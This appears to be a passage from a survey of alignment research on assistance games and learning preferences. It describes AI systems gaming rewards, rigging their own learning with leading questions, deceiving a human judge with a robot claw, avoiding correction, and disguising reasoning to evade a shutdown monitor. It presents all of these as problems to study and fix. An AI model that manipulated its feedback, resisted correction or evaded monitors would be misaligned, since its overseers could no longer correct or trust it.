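REVOIR looks only one step ahead, so it can miss a pair of questions that would be worth asking together. In ADAPT, it also has to ask all its questions before it starts to cook, whereas the pie-making robot waited to ask until the answer mattered. All the users were simulated. When nine people took the user's place and judged recorded conversations, they agreed with the simulated user on 72 of 89 answers, but with only 8 of its 18 rejections. Real users may therefore be easier to satisfy than the simulated one, which would make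 asking less valuable.

### Stopping before the truth is known

A robot that asks only when the expected benefit exceeds the burden of asking will sometimes settle permanently on the wrong preference. Suppose it makes a drink every morning for a person who is too polite to complain, with a daily discount factor of 0.9. If it assigns probability 0.95 to the person preferring coffee, it loses an average of 1 unit of reward each morning compared with knowing the truth. The discounted loss over all future mornings is 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10, so a reliable answer is worth 10. At probability 0.99, it is worth only 2. If finding out for certain reduces reward by 3, the robot should do so at 0.95 but not at 0.99. Among people for whom it stops at 0.99, one in a hundred will get the wrong drink every morning, and because they don't complain, the robot will never find out.

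The economist Michael Rothschild made this point in 1974 about a shop that experiments to find the most profitable price. Even if the owner experiments optimally, the shop may settle on the wrong price forever. Stopping is still rational, because the owner would expect to lose more by continuing to experiment. The more the robot cares about the future, the longer it should go on learning. With a discount factor of 0.99, the answer at a belief of 0.99 is worth 20, and the robot should give up 3 to get it.

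A person and a robot provably do as well as each can eventually, given what the other does, even in a very general assistance game where neither sees everything the other does. The robot in this proof never observes the reward. It uses *Thompson sampling*, drawing one hypothesis at random according to its belief and acting for a while as if that hypothesis were true. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, explain that this works because the probability of the truth never falls to zero, so the robot keeps returning to the true hypothesis and becomes familiar with the best behaviour.

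The proof needs two strong assumptions about the person. The first is that their behaviour approaches the best possible. The second, *teachability*, is that if the robot keeps misjudging the value of some policy, the person keeps losing reward by not correcting it. Together they imply that the person will eventually teach the robot whatever it needs to know. The polite tea drinker violates the first assumption, because they could get the right drink every morning by saying one word but don't.

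The first assumption is also awkward because an assistant should be able to help people who never learn to act optimally. It becomes a little more plausible if the robot's help makes the person better at getting what they want. The second assumption combines several requirements. The person has to notice the mistake, find a way to explain it, and live with the consequences long enough to make the effort worthwhile. Even if both assumptions hold, the result guarantees only an equilibrium, so both players might still be better off if they changed their behaviour together.

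### Mistakes that cannot be undone

A robot can also learn by trying something and watching how the person reacts. Suppose a new cleaning spray makes the worktop shinier but leaves faint marks, and the robot thinks there is a 70% chance that the person won't mind the marks. Using the spray is worth 1 a day if the person doesn't mind and −5 a day if they do, and the discount factor is 0.9.

If the marks fade overnight, trying the spray once has an expected value of −0.8 on the first day. The robot then knows whether to keep using it, which is worth 0.7 × 9 = 6.3 over the following days, so the trial is worth 5.5 in total. Asking first is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 if the answer is reliable and the question places no burden on the person. The robot should therefore ask instead of experimenting if the burden is at most 1.5. If the marks are permanent, the trial is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 50 = −8. Without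 asking, the robot's best choice is to leave the spray alone, which is worth 0, so it should now ask if the burden is at most 7.

Many guarantees in learning theory don't account for this difference. An agent is *asymptotically optimal* if it eventually does as well as possible from whatever situation it has reached. A robot that has ruined the worktop meets this standard once it does the best anyone can with a ruined worktop. Cohen and colleagues prove that an agent guaranteed to become optimal in this sense in every computable environment has to keep trying everything. If it can never secure near-perfect reward forever, every event it could cause will therefore either happen or become impossible. One such event is its own destruction, so the agent will eventually be destroyed or lose the ability to destroy itself. For a capable agent, losing that ability would be a serious loss of power.

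Such an agent is too reckless, but a Bayesian agent can be so cautious that it avoids everything unfamiliar in case it is a trap. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, shows that a more sophisticated decision rule can't solve this problem. Suppose one button gives a reward of 1 every time, another leads to a state that gives 0 forever, and the agent can't tell them apart beforehand. Whatever rule the agent follows, it can expect to lose a fixed share of all future reward in at least one arrangement of the buttons.

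Kosoy's solution is an advisor who can act on the agent's behalf while the agent watches. The advisor has to be "sane", meaning they never walk into a trap and have at least a small chance of taking the best action. The agent draws a hypothesis from its belief and follows the best policy for it. But before each action, it checks all the hypotheses it still considers possible. If the advisor would never take that action under even one of them, the agent lets the advisor decide.

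With a discount factor γ, the total loss grows as (1 − γ)^(−3/4) and the number of times the agent asks for help grows as (1 − γ)^(−1/4). If γ is 0.9999, the agent effectively plans 10,000 steps ahead. Ignoring constants, its total loss is then about 1,000 and it asks for help about ten times. The constants increase with the number of hypotheses and can be large. The analysis also covers only a finite number of situations.

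Real environments rarely repeat exactly, which makes it harder to know when to ask. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, prove that in general an algorithm must either constantly ask a mentor for help or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. Both the rate of asking and the risk of catastrophe can fall over time if the mentor's behavior is simple enough to learn in settings where mistakes are harmless.

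*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends this to an agent that also has to earn reward. The agent asks when its situation is unlike any it has met before, and otherwise relies on what it learned in similar ones. Over time, its average loss compared with the mentor and the rate at which it asks both approach zero. But when n numbers describe each situation, the total loss over T steps can grow as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). With ten numbers and a million steps, the bound on average loss per step is still about half its starting value, again ignoring constants.

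In these results, the agent is unsure how the world works but doesn't have to infer the reward from the advisor's behaviour. *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* drops that simplification, so the agent knows neither the environment nor the reward, while the advisor knows both. The agent learns both which actions are safe and what the advisor values by watching the advisor. If the truth is among its hypotheses, a Bayesian agent that plans far enough ahead will obtain most of the available reward.

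An advisor who only avoids disasters reveals little else about what they want. According to *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, such an advisor is enough for an agent that can observe its reward, but an agent that has to learn the reward needs an advisor whose most likely choice is always the best one.

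## Can the robot steer what it learns?

Suppose the kitchen robot asks each person which drink they want, then earns reward for making the drink they name. Its coffee is worth 1 to people who want coffee, but its tea is poor and worth only 0.6 to people who want tea. Seven people in ten want coffee. If the robot asks "What would you like?", everyone answers truthfully and it earns 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.88 on average. If it asks "Coffee as usual?", most tea drinkers are too polite to object, so 95% of people say yes. The robot then earns 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.98, so it does better with the leading question. The people get only 0.73 on average, because a quarter of them end up with coffee they don't want.

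A robot whose reward depends on θ would ask the open question if it knows how people respond to leading questions. It would treat a "yes" to the leading question as weak evidence, so it expects a reward of 0.73 from asking that question and 0.88 from asking the open one. The problem arises when the robot's reward is determined by the answer itself.

*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) describes how an agent that learns its values as it goes has a motive to manipulate the learning if the values it is about to learn conflict with its current ones. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) shows which kinds of learning an agent can steer and what it may do as a result. That paper covers influence over what the robot concludes, while *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) covers the separate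 problem of influence over what the person wants.

### What counts as a learning process

The robot takes n actions and makes an observation after each one, which gives a complete history, h_n = a₁o₁a₂o₂…a_n o_n. A *learning process*, ρ (rho), is any rule that turns a complete history into a probability distribution over reward functions, P(R | h_n, ρ). This definition is deliberately broad enough to cover both Bayesian inference from behaviour and a robot that writes "coffee" on a piece of paper and then reads it.

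The *environment*, μ, fixes how likely each observation is after each action, and the robot has a prior ξ over environments. Armstrong and colleagues assume that the robot maximises the reward function it ends up with. The value of a policy π is therefore

V(π) = Σ_{h_n} P(h_n | π, ξ) Σ_R P(R | h_n, ρ) R(h_n),

where R(h_n) is the total reward that R gives to the whole history. The robot's actions enter this formula twice. They affect how well the robot does under each reward function, and they affect which reward function applies.

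A process is *uninfluenceable* if the second effect is only a matter of finding things out. There must be some rule η (eta) that assigns reward functions to environments, so that

P(R | h_n, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) P(μ | h_n, ξ).

The environment then determines the reward function before the robot acts, and the history only helps the robot work out which environment it is in.

*Unriggable* is a weaker condition. Let e(h_n) = Σ_R P(R | h_n, ρ) R be the average of the reward functions that a history leaves open, weighted by their probabilities. A process is unriggable if, from any point h_m in the interaction,

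Σ_{h_n} P(h_n | h_m, π, ξ) e(h_n)

is the same for every policy π. The robot may still learn a great deal, but it cannot expect to push the result in a chosen direction. This extends conservation of expected evidence to a robot that chooses its own actions. The kitchen robot's rule fails the test, because the average is 70% coffee after the open question and 95% coffee after the leading one.

### One question to a parent

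Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a child who wants to become either a banker or a doctor and asks one parent for advice. That parent's answer determines the child's reward function. Being a banker is easier, so the banker reward function gives a reward of 10 and the doctor reward function gives 1. The learning rule stays the same throughout, but its properties depend on what the child believes the parents would say.

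| Child's prior | Result of asking mother | Result of asking father | Type of process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, with even odds on either career | Banker or doctor, 50% each | Banker or doctor, 50% each | Uninfluenceable |
| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | Banker or doctor, 50% each | Banker or doctor, 50% each | Unriggable but influenceable |
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | Banker | Doctor | Riggable |

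If the parents agree on a career, their shared answer is a fact that the child can discover by asking either one. But if the child is certain that they disagree, it chooses a career by choosing which parent to ask.

With four equally likely combinations of the parents' answers, the child cannot change the odds of becoming a banker. The process is still influenceable, because when the parents disagree, the child's choice of which parent to ask decides the career, although the child doesn't know beforehand which way. Suppose a rule η assigned a reward function to a family in which the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". If the child asks the mother, it becomes certain of the banker reward function, even though it thinks the father is equally likely to agree or disagree. That is possible only if η assigns banker to both kinds of family, including this one. If the child asks the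 father instead, the same reasoning requires η to assign doctor to this family, and no rule can do both.

### What the two conditions guarantee

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because the environment alone determines the reward function and the robot's beliefs about the environment obey conservation of expected evidence.

The converse holds only in a weaker sense. Armstrong and colleagues prove that for any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one that gives the same average reward function after every complete history, provided the set of environments is large enough. A policy's value depends only on those averages, so the same policies are optimal under both processes. The set may have to include environments that could never occur.

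The construction can also produce strange reward functions. For the child with four equally likely families, it assigns these:

| Mother would say | Father would say | Assigned reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Banker | Banker | 1.5 × banker − 0.5 × doctor |
| Banker | Doctor | 0.5 × banker + 0.5 × doctor |
| Doctor | Banker | 0.5 × banker + 0.5 × doctor |
| Doctor | Doctor | 1.5 × doctor − 0.5 × banker |

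If the mother says "banker", the first two rows are equally likely and average exactly to the banker reward function. The same holds for the other answers. An unriggable learner therefore behaves as if it were learning some fact about the world, but that fact may not be one that anyone wanted it to learn. In this example, the fact includes a partial dislike of the other career.

In a chess example, a fair coin decides whether an agent plays white or black, and the agent normally gets a reward of 1 if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can choose to swap the rewards without swapping the sides, so that it gets the reward when it loses. With or without the swap, there is a 50% chance that the agent's reward is for a white win, so the expected reward function stays the same and the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning. An agent that would win half its games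 can raise its average reward from 0.5 to nearly 1 by swapping and then playing badly, which is the opposite of what its designers intended.

Unriggability does rule out one kind of absurd behaviour. A policy *sacrifices reward with certainty* if some other policy is sure to do better under every reward function the process could select. Armstrong and colleagues prove that the best policy for an unriggable process never does this. The best policy for a riggable process can sacrifice reward in this way. Suppose the child knows that the mother will say banker and the father doctor, and asking the mother now carries a penalty of 1 under either reward function.

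| | Under the banker reward function | Under the doctor reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Asks mother | 9 | 0 |
| Asks father | 10 | 1 |

Asking the father is better by 1 in both columns. But the child asks the mother, because a child who asks her becomes a banker and scores 9, while one who asks the father becomes a doctor and scores 1.

Armstrong and colleagues prove that a process is riggable if and only if its reward functions can be relabelled so that the best policy sacrifices reward with certainty. Relabelling keeps how histories select reward functions but changes what those functions reward, while preserving weighted averages.

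The proof starts at a point where two actions, a and a′, lead on average to different reward functions. It relabels these functions so that the one reached through a gives a reward of 1 after a and 2 after a′, while the one reached through a′ gives −1 after a and 0 after a′. The agent would get 1 by taking a and 0 by taking a′, so it takes a, even though the reward after a′ is higher by 1 under both functions.

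Whether a riggable process does harm depends on the actual rewards. If the kitchen robot made tea as well as it makes coffee, it would gain nothing from the leading question. A designer who relies on this has to know in advance that no candidate reward function will be easier to satisfy than the others. But designers usually build a learning robot because they don't know the right reward function.

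### Pointless questions and avoided ones

Armstrong and colleagues also trained agents on the career problem in a small grid. From the agent's starting square, the father is one square west, the mother two squares east, the money one square north, and a stethoscope one square south. Reaching the money gives a reward of 10 under the banker reward function, and reaching the stethoscope gives a reward of 1 under the doctor reward function. Both functions subtract 0.1 every turn. The first parent the agent visits tells it which function is correct. If it visits neither, it continues to assign each function a 50% probability.

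The researchers compared this standard agent with one that learned what the mother would say, and they treated her answer as the correct reward function. Both agents used Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action by trial and error. In the table, "nominal" reward is what the standard agent scores under its own reward function, and "true" reward is what it scores under the mother's answer.

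| What the agent believes | What the standard agent does | Nominal reward | True reward | Other agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | Visits mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say doctor | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks father, then follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
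| They agree, even odds on which career | Asks father, then follows his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the agent already knows that the mother will say "banker", but its rule makes the banker reward function certain only once she has said so. The agent therefore asks her anyway, and the trip takes five turns instead of one.

The second row shows the reverse. The agent knows that either parent would say "doctor", and that hearing this would limit the reward to less than 1. If it doesn't ask, it keeps a 50% weight on the banker reward function, so it values the money at 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. It therefore avoids asking and fetches the money, which is worth nothing under the correct reward function.

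In the third row, the father is nearer than the mother, and the agent cares only about getting an answer. Asking him takes three turns and gives a nominal average of 5.2, which is half of 9.7 plus half of 0.7. But the parents disagree half the time, and then the agent pursues the wrong career and earns −0.3. Its true average is therefore half of 5.2 plus half of −0.3, or 2.45. This process is unriggable, yet the agent earns less than half of what it would have earned by making the slower trip to the mother.

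The grid has only twelve squares, and someone could work out these scores by hand, so the experiments illustrate the theory but don't show how common such behaviour is elsewhere. Other systems that learn from human judgements do have the same underlying weakness. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts a case in which researchers trained a robot claw to grasp an object by having a person judge its attempts. The system learned to put the claw between the camera and the object, and the person, who saw the scene from only one angle, mistook this for grasping and rewarded it.

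A language model can also affect the evidence that trains it, because in reinforcement learning from human feedback the model usually writes the answers that people compare. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) studies what happens if a model's better answers also tend to show an unwanted habit. A comparison reveals which answer someone prefers but not why, so training can reward the habit along with the quality. In the main experiment, the habit was needlessly using a particular word, and it rose from about 19% of answers to nearly all of them. The judge that ranked the answers did not favour the word when quality was equal. Human judges similarly preferred the better answers that contained it.

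Hahm and colleagues deliberately created the link between answer quality and the habit. Their result shows that such a link is enough for training to amplify the habit, but not that ordinary models have one. The model did not need to plan, because its existing behaviour shaped the feedback and training then strengthened that behaviour. Armstrong and colleagues' robot, by contrast, steers its learning because it foresees the gain. More accurate feedback would not fix the problem in Hahm and colleagues' model, since the judges were already right about which answers were better.

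### Learning what someone would have said

It can be hard to tell from a process's description whether it is uninfluenceable. *Learning and manipulating learning*, a plain-language introduction to the 2020 paper, uses the old puzzle of two guards, one who always lies and one who always tells the truth. A robot has to find out whether people prefer cake or death. It could ask one guard at random and accept the answer, or it could work out which guard is truthful and, once it is sure, ask that one.

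The careful plan lets the robot manipulate what it learns. Suppose the robot is 99% sure which guard is truthful, expects that guard to say "cake", and finds death easier to provide. The robot can stop investigating so that it never has to accept the answer, or force the guard to say "death" before it makes the last check. The careless plan is uninfluenceable because the robot learns only what the guard would say, which was settled before it asked. But the robot can still learn the wrong thing about what people want, because the guard is lying half the time.

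Armstrong and colleagues' repair keeps the sensible source of information and removes the opportunity. They compare three instructions about an envelope:

1. Maximise the reward function that someone wrote in this envelope an hour ago.
2. Maximise the reward function that will be in this envelope in an hour's time.
3. Maximise the reward function that would have been in this envelope in an hour's time if nobody had turned you on.

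The robot can cheat on the second instruction by writing its own note. It can still write a note under the third, but the robot learns nothing from that note about what would have been there if the robot had not written one.

The general method starts from any learning process ρ and a fixed default policy π. It defines the correct reward function in each environment as the one that ρ would have produced if the robot had followed π:

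P(R | η_π, μ) = Σ_{h_n} P(h_n | π, μ) P(R | h_n, ρ).

The environment and the default policy determine the right-hand side, so the process is uninfluenceable whatever ρ was like. In the grid, the default policy was to walk east to the mother, so the comparison agent was learning what she would say. In the kitchen, the default could be to ask the open question, "What would you like?" The robot would then try to make whatever drink the person would have named in reply, and a "yes" to "Coffee as usual?" would leave it in some doubt about which drink that was.

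Another repair, purely algebraic, adjusts the reward functions after each action until their average no longer depends on the policy. This makes the learning process unriggable, but it can produce the same odd combinations as before, such as 1.5 times one reward function minus 0.5 times another.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, arrive at the counterfactual method in a different way. They study *feedback tampering*, in which an agent influences how people train or update its reward function. In one of their examples, an agent gets more reward by avoiding the user who would have corrected it. Armstrong and colleagues describe riggability as akin to an incentive for feedback tampering. Everitt and colleagues draw causal diagrams and look for paths that run from the agent's action through the feedback to its reward.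 Without such a path, the agent has nothing to gain by corrupting the feedback.

Two designs remove the path. In *direct learning*, which includes assistance games, the reward depends on the person's fixed preferences, and the feedback is only evidence about them. In the counterfactual design, the reward depends on the feedback the person would have given under a safe default policy. Under certain assumptions, an agent with either design has no reason to influence the feedback except to make it more informative. One assumption is that the reward does not depend on the feedback itself, which would fail if, for example, the person enjoyed being asked.

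Wanting better information is usually good in an assistant, but Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent might forcefully interrogate someone to get it. The two designs also have different weaknesses:

| | Direct learning | Counterfactual learning |
|---|---|---|
| What the designer must supply | A prior and an observation model, which the agent can't learn because it never sees the true reward | A safe default policy |
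| What must hold | The observation model is right, even for feedback the agent has distorted | People's feedback works the same way in the real and the imagined case |
| Which real feedback it may ignore | Anything the observation model treats as uninformative | Anything the person would not have said under the default policy |

A strict counterfactual robot can ignore an instruction that its own actions prompted. Suppose the default policy is to ask once at eight o'clock, and at nine the robot spills coffee on the person's papers. The person tells it to stop making hot drinks. Under the default policy there might have been no spill and no such instruction, so the robot would keep making them. Both designs can also require a lot of computation.

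Even when these methods work, they protect only the choice of reward function. A comment on *Learning and manipulating learning* describes a robot that is certain from the start that its reward is how much a person smiles. Nothing can rig its learning, because it has nothing to learn, but it has a strong incentive to drug the person into smiling.

### Can a Bayesian robot rig its learning?

In the discussion of *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?*, Rohin Shah, who also worked on the pie-making robot, objected to Armstrong's heroin example. Shah argued that rigging depends on a particular, avoidable design in which the robot has two parts. An estimator updates a belief about the reward function by a fixed rule and scores the whole episode at the end. An actor with an accurate model of the world chooses actions to maximize that score. The actor's model includes facts that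 the estimator lacks, such as how people respond to leading questions, so the actor can steer the estimator towards a reward that is easy to earn.

In an assistance game, a single agent both learns the human's preferences, θ, and acts on them. Because θ is fixed from the start, the robot would account for its own manipulation when updating its beliefs about θ. In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, θ is part of the environment and the learning process is uninfluenceable, so their theorem supports Shah's argument.

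This holds even if the robot's model of the person is wrong. Suppose it mistakenly believes that people answer leading and open questions equally truthfully. It expects to hear "coffee" 70% of the time whichever it asks, so it has no reason to prefer the leading question. It may still ask that question by chance and draw the wrong conclusion, but it will not have chosen the question to reach that conclusion.

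The first part of Armstrong's reply is that a process can have a prior and an update rule without being uninfluenceable. *Learning and manipulating learning* gives the example of a coin that someone has tossed and left on a rock. The robot starts at 50% for heads and later adopts whatever it last saw. This looks like ordinary learning, but the robot can influence the result because it may pick up the coin and turn it over. The rule "Start at 50% for cake and 50% for death, and go by what the programmer says" has the same flaw if the robot can influence the programmer.

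The other part of the reply concerns robots that satisfy all of Shah's conditions. Suppose the kitchen robot knows enough about people to predict that someone will say "tea" to the open question and "coffee" to the leading one. It also assumes that people always say what they want. No simple preference for either drink fits both answers, but a conditional one does:

R = coffee, if the robot asked the leading question; tea, if it asked the open one.

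This reward function assigns 1 to the leading question followed by coffee and 0.6 to the open question followed by tea. The robot therefore asks the leading question and makes coffee, as the rigging robot did. Its belief obeys the laws of probability, it uses a single fixed reward function, and no part of it has misled another.

A designer can't simply exclude conditional reward functions, because people have them. A patient may want an operation only if they have consented to it, and a robot that cares about that patient has a legitimate reason to seek consent. The designer has to specify which ways of getting a "yes" count as consent and which count as pressure. Making that distinction requires normative assumptions of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann called for.

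The two arguments are compatible. Shah's argument shows that an ideal robot never gains by misleading itself, as judged by its own prior and observation model. Armstrong's shows that a robot can meet this standard and still do something the person would call manipulation. The good kitchen robot differs from the bad one because its observation model allows for politeness, and Bayes' rule can't add that if the designer left it out. Real robots also only approximate Bayesian updating, and *Learning and manipulating learning* warns that mixing it with approximations may make the process exploitable again.

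*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) finds that when the person cannot see everything the robot sees, even a robot that fully shares the person's reward can have reasons to interfere with what the person observes. None of these reasons requires the robot to rig its own belief about θ. The first is harmless in itself, since changing what the person sees can pass on information that only the robot has. The second arises when the person decides by immediate reward alone, and it disappears if the person plays optimally or can tell the robot their preferences directly. The third arises when the person makes irrational decisions. In the paper's experimental model, more private information gave a stronger incentive to interfere.

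### Changing the process while it runs

Armstrong and colleagues warn, of their own proposal, that a learning process people can modify while it is running will almost certainly be riggable, because the robot can influence whether and how they modify it. Designers of an uninfluenceable process must therefore settle a great deal in advance, including what terms such as "asking" and "parent" refer to. Armstrong and colleagues leave open whether there are compromises that are almost unriggable but easier to specify and change.

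Fixing everything in advance is also dangerous. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) analyses agents whose designers specify the reward function once, before the agent has learned about its environment, and argues that an agent should be able to do better by updating its reward function as it goes. It may learn what to change from the designer's reactions to what it does, from the designer's answers when it asks about outcomes it is unsure of, or from evidence in the environment about what the designer wants. All three let people repair mistakes in the original reward function, but the first two also give the agent some influence over what it learns.

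One response, from Everitt and colleagues, is an agent that uses an uninfluenceable learning process and plans as if that process would never change. The agent therefore has no reason to prevent a change or cause one. If the learning starts to cause problems, people can replace the process with one that keeps the current reward function.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) turns almost any goal into one with a similar property. Suppose the kitchen robot has the goal of making coffee, and the person in the hall might correct it. Under this goal, going straight to the kitchen is worth 10 if the robot ignores any correction and 6 if it accepts one. Going round by the garden avoids the person but takes longer, so it is worth 8 either way.

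| Action | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Straight, refuse corrections | 10 | 10 |
| Straight, accept corrections | 6 | 10 + δ |
| Garden, refuse corrections | 8 | 8 |
| Garden, accept corrections | 8 | 8 + δ |

Hudson's method first lets the robot refuse corrections without penalty, which makes the detour a waste of time. It then scores every action as though the robot would refuse, and adds a small bonus δ for accepting. The robot therefore goes straight to the kitchen and accepts any correction the person gives. The robot receives this score when it chooses the action, before the action takes effect, so it can't raise the score by changing its own goal afterwards.

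The method produced the intended behaviour in grid tests. With language models, a version that changed only the prompt greatly reduced how often the models disguised their reasoning to avoid a monitor that could have them shut down. The guarantee doesn't cover cases where a route that avoids correction is the same length as the direct route, because both score equally well. The method also gives the robot no new reason to look for the person and ask, because the robot plans as if it will refuse every correction and so doesn't count the benefit of receiving one. An assistance-game robot does count that benefit, but it needs a correct model of the person to interpret what it hears.

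Shortening the robot's horizon also limits steering. *MONA* (2025) trains an agent to maximise only its immediate reward, which includes an overseer's approval of how useful the action seems for the future. The paper proves that such an agent has no incentive to control the states and rewards of later steps, whereas an ordinary reinforcement learning agent does. A kitchen robot trained this way would not act on Monday to get the person to say "coffee" on Tuesday. It would still have an incentive to win the overseer's approval on Monday, so the method depends on the overseer being able to recognise a leading question.

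## What if there is no single fixed preference to learn?

Most of the methods so far assume that θ has a definite value, which the person knows and the robot has to learn. But someone who has hardly ever drunk herbal tea may not know whether they like it better than coffee. People's preferences also change, sometimes because of the robot, and some of their values may not fit on a single scale. Most kitchens also serve more than one person, and those people may have different preferences.

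### People who are still finding out what they like

Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, study a robot that helps someone who learns from experience. A multi-armed bandit is a standard model of trial and error, named after slot machines. The player repeatedly picks one of several arms, each with its own unknown average payout. In the assistive version, each round has three steps:

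1. The person asks for an arm, based on the rewards they have had so far.
2. The robot pulls that arm or a different one.
3. The person sees which arm the robot pulled and receives the reward, which the robot can't see.

The pair's *regret* is the total reward they lose compared with always pulling the best arm.

The robot's job is easy if the person already knows the best arm and asks for it more often than any other. The robot can then pull whichever arm the person has requested most. For example, with two drinks, a person who asks for the right one 80% of the time, and a loss of 1 for each wrong drink, the total expected loss is at most 5, however long the robot serves them. In general, someone who has to learn the best arm from its rewards can't do this well, because their expected loss grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

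The same robot can fail with a person who is still learning. Suppose the person knows that coffee is worth 0.5 to them on average. Herbal tea is worth 1 on 70% of days and 0 on the rest, but they don't know this. They try the tea first and then always ask for the drink with the best average so far. The robot serves the most frequent request, or the latest one if there is a tie. If the first cup of tea disappoints (probability 0.3), the person asks for coffee from then on and the robot serves it. Unlike random slips, this early mistake doesn't even out over time, because neither of them tries the tea again, and the person loses an average of 0.2 a day.

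Chan and colleagues prove that a robot can avoid this if the person asks most often for the drink with the best average so far. The robot serves each drink on a schedule that never ends but becomes sparser, whatever the person asks for. For example, it might serve tea on days 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. On all other days it serves the most frequently requested drink. The average loss per day then shrinks to zero, although the robot never sees a reward.

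A person who learns badly alone can be easier to help than one who learns well. Suppose coffee is also either good or bad on a given day, with equal probability, and the person asks for the same drink after a good cup and switches after a bad one. Alone, they will drink coffee, the worse option, on 37.5% of days for as long as they follow this rule. But a robot can infer from each request exactly whether the last cup was good, so it can choose the drinks as if it had received the rewards itself. Chan and colleagues prove that the pair can match the best possible learner this way.

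The experiment testing this used simulated people, four arms and 50 rounds. The table gives the change in total reward compared with the person acting alone.

| How the person learns | Robot knows how they learn | Robot assumes they already know |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats after a good result, switches after a bad one | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Usually picks the best average so far | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Favours options that might turn out well | +2.43 | +1.28 |
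| Picks each option as often as it seems likely to be best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Follows a near-optimal rule | −0.71 | −1.50 |

With help, the person who switched after every bad result had a regret of 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best learner acting alone. The near-optimal learner did slightly worse with help because the training method found only approximately optimal robots. Across a range of learning rules, regret with help was lower when the person's first few requests revealed more about the best arm.

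In another version, the robot could either pull an arm itself or let the person choose. It learned to first give the person a variety of experiences, then watch what they chose, and finally pull the arm they seemed to like best. A robot trained with people who already knew their preferences skipped the first stage. The results depend on how closely real people follow these simple rules, which the simulations could not test.

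Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, show that watching someone learn can resolve an ambiguity that would remain however long the robot watched an experienced person. In the earlier kettle example, a person who wants coffee behaves exactly like one who enjoys boiling the kettle, doesn't care about coffee and dislikes tea. Suppose both are new to the kitchen and at first expect to be indifferent to both drinks. Trying coffee makes the first person more interested in it, and trying tea puts the second person off it. Neither is affected by trying the other drink. The robot can distinguish them by how their behaviour changes.

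Giles and Chan ran simulations with four reward functions that a robot could not tell apart by watching an experienced person. When the robot watched a learner instead, with β = 5, its belief in the true reward function approached certainty. In a separate grid task with 25 candidate reward functions, a robot that mistook a learner for an experienced person gave the true one a final probability barely above its prior of 4%. The earliest demonstrations misled it most, which supports the common practice of letting people rehearse before researchers record them. Assuming the wrong speed or style of learning usually did less harm than assuming no learning.

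### Preferences that change

In the bandit, the person's taste for tea stays the same and only their knowledge of it improves. A robot can therefore aim for what they would want if they were better informed. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that this doesn't work when someone's tastes drift or when they deliberately take up a new way of life. Their later preferences are different from their earlier ones but no better informed.

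*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* models changing preferences by letting the robot's actions change θ as well as the state of the world. Each value of θ gives a reward function that can score any event, including events that happen while the person has a different θ. Someone therefore has to decide which values of θ to use when scoring events.

Suppose the kitchen robot makes excellent coffee but poor tea. A coffee drinker values its coffee at 1, a tea drinker values its tea at 0.6, and both value the wrong drink at −1 and no drink at 0. The robot works for a tea drinker who would remain one if left alone but would become a coffee drinker after 30 days of coffee. The paper compares eight objectives, which would give the following results in this example.

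| What the robot maximises | What it does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Each day's reward, scored by that day's preferences | Converts the person if it plans more than 150 days ahead | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Every day's reward, scored by the final preferences | Converts them if it plans at least 30 days ahead | Ignores what the earlier person wanted |
| Every day's reward, scored by the initial preferences | Makes tea | Continues even if the person comes to prefer coffee by themselves |
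| Reward scored by the preferences they would have had without the robot | Makes tea | Gives up on helping them develop better preferences |
| Each day's reward, with any influence on preferences forbidden | Makes tea | Often leaves nothing the robot may do |
| Today's reward only | Makes tea | Overlooks later harm |
| Reward scored by one "correct" set of preferences | Depends on which set | Somebody has to decide what is correct |
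| Only what every possible set of preferences rates at least as well as inaction | Makes nothing | Often leaves nothing the robot may do |

The figure of 150 days comes from comparing total rewards. Over H days, converting the person gives −30 for the first month and H − 30 afterwards, while making tea gives 0.6H. Converting them gives the higher total once H exceeds 150. The paper proves a more general version for cases with a single, irreversible change of preferences. If the best average reward after the change is higher than the best without it, a robot that plans far enough ahead will cause the change.

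Several objectives work for the tea drinker but fail elsewhere. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An assistant that judges every outcome by his initial preferences will push him into that life and keep him there. An assistant that considers only today's reward will show people clickbait, which pleases them briefly but makes them trust its recommendations less. An assistant that planned further ahead would take that harm into account, so shortening the robot's planning horizon removes some reasons to influence people but can add others.

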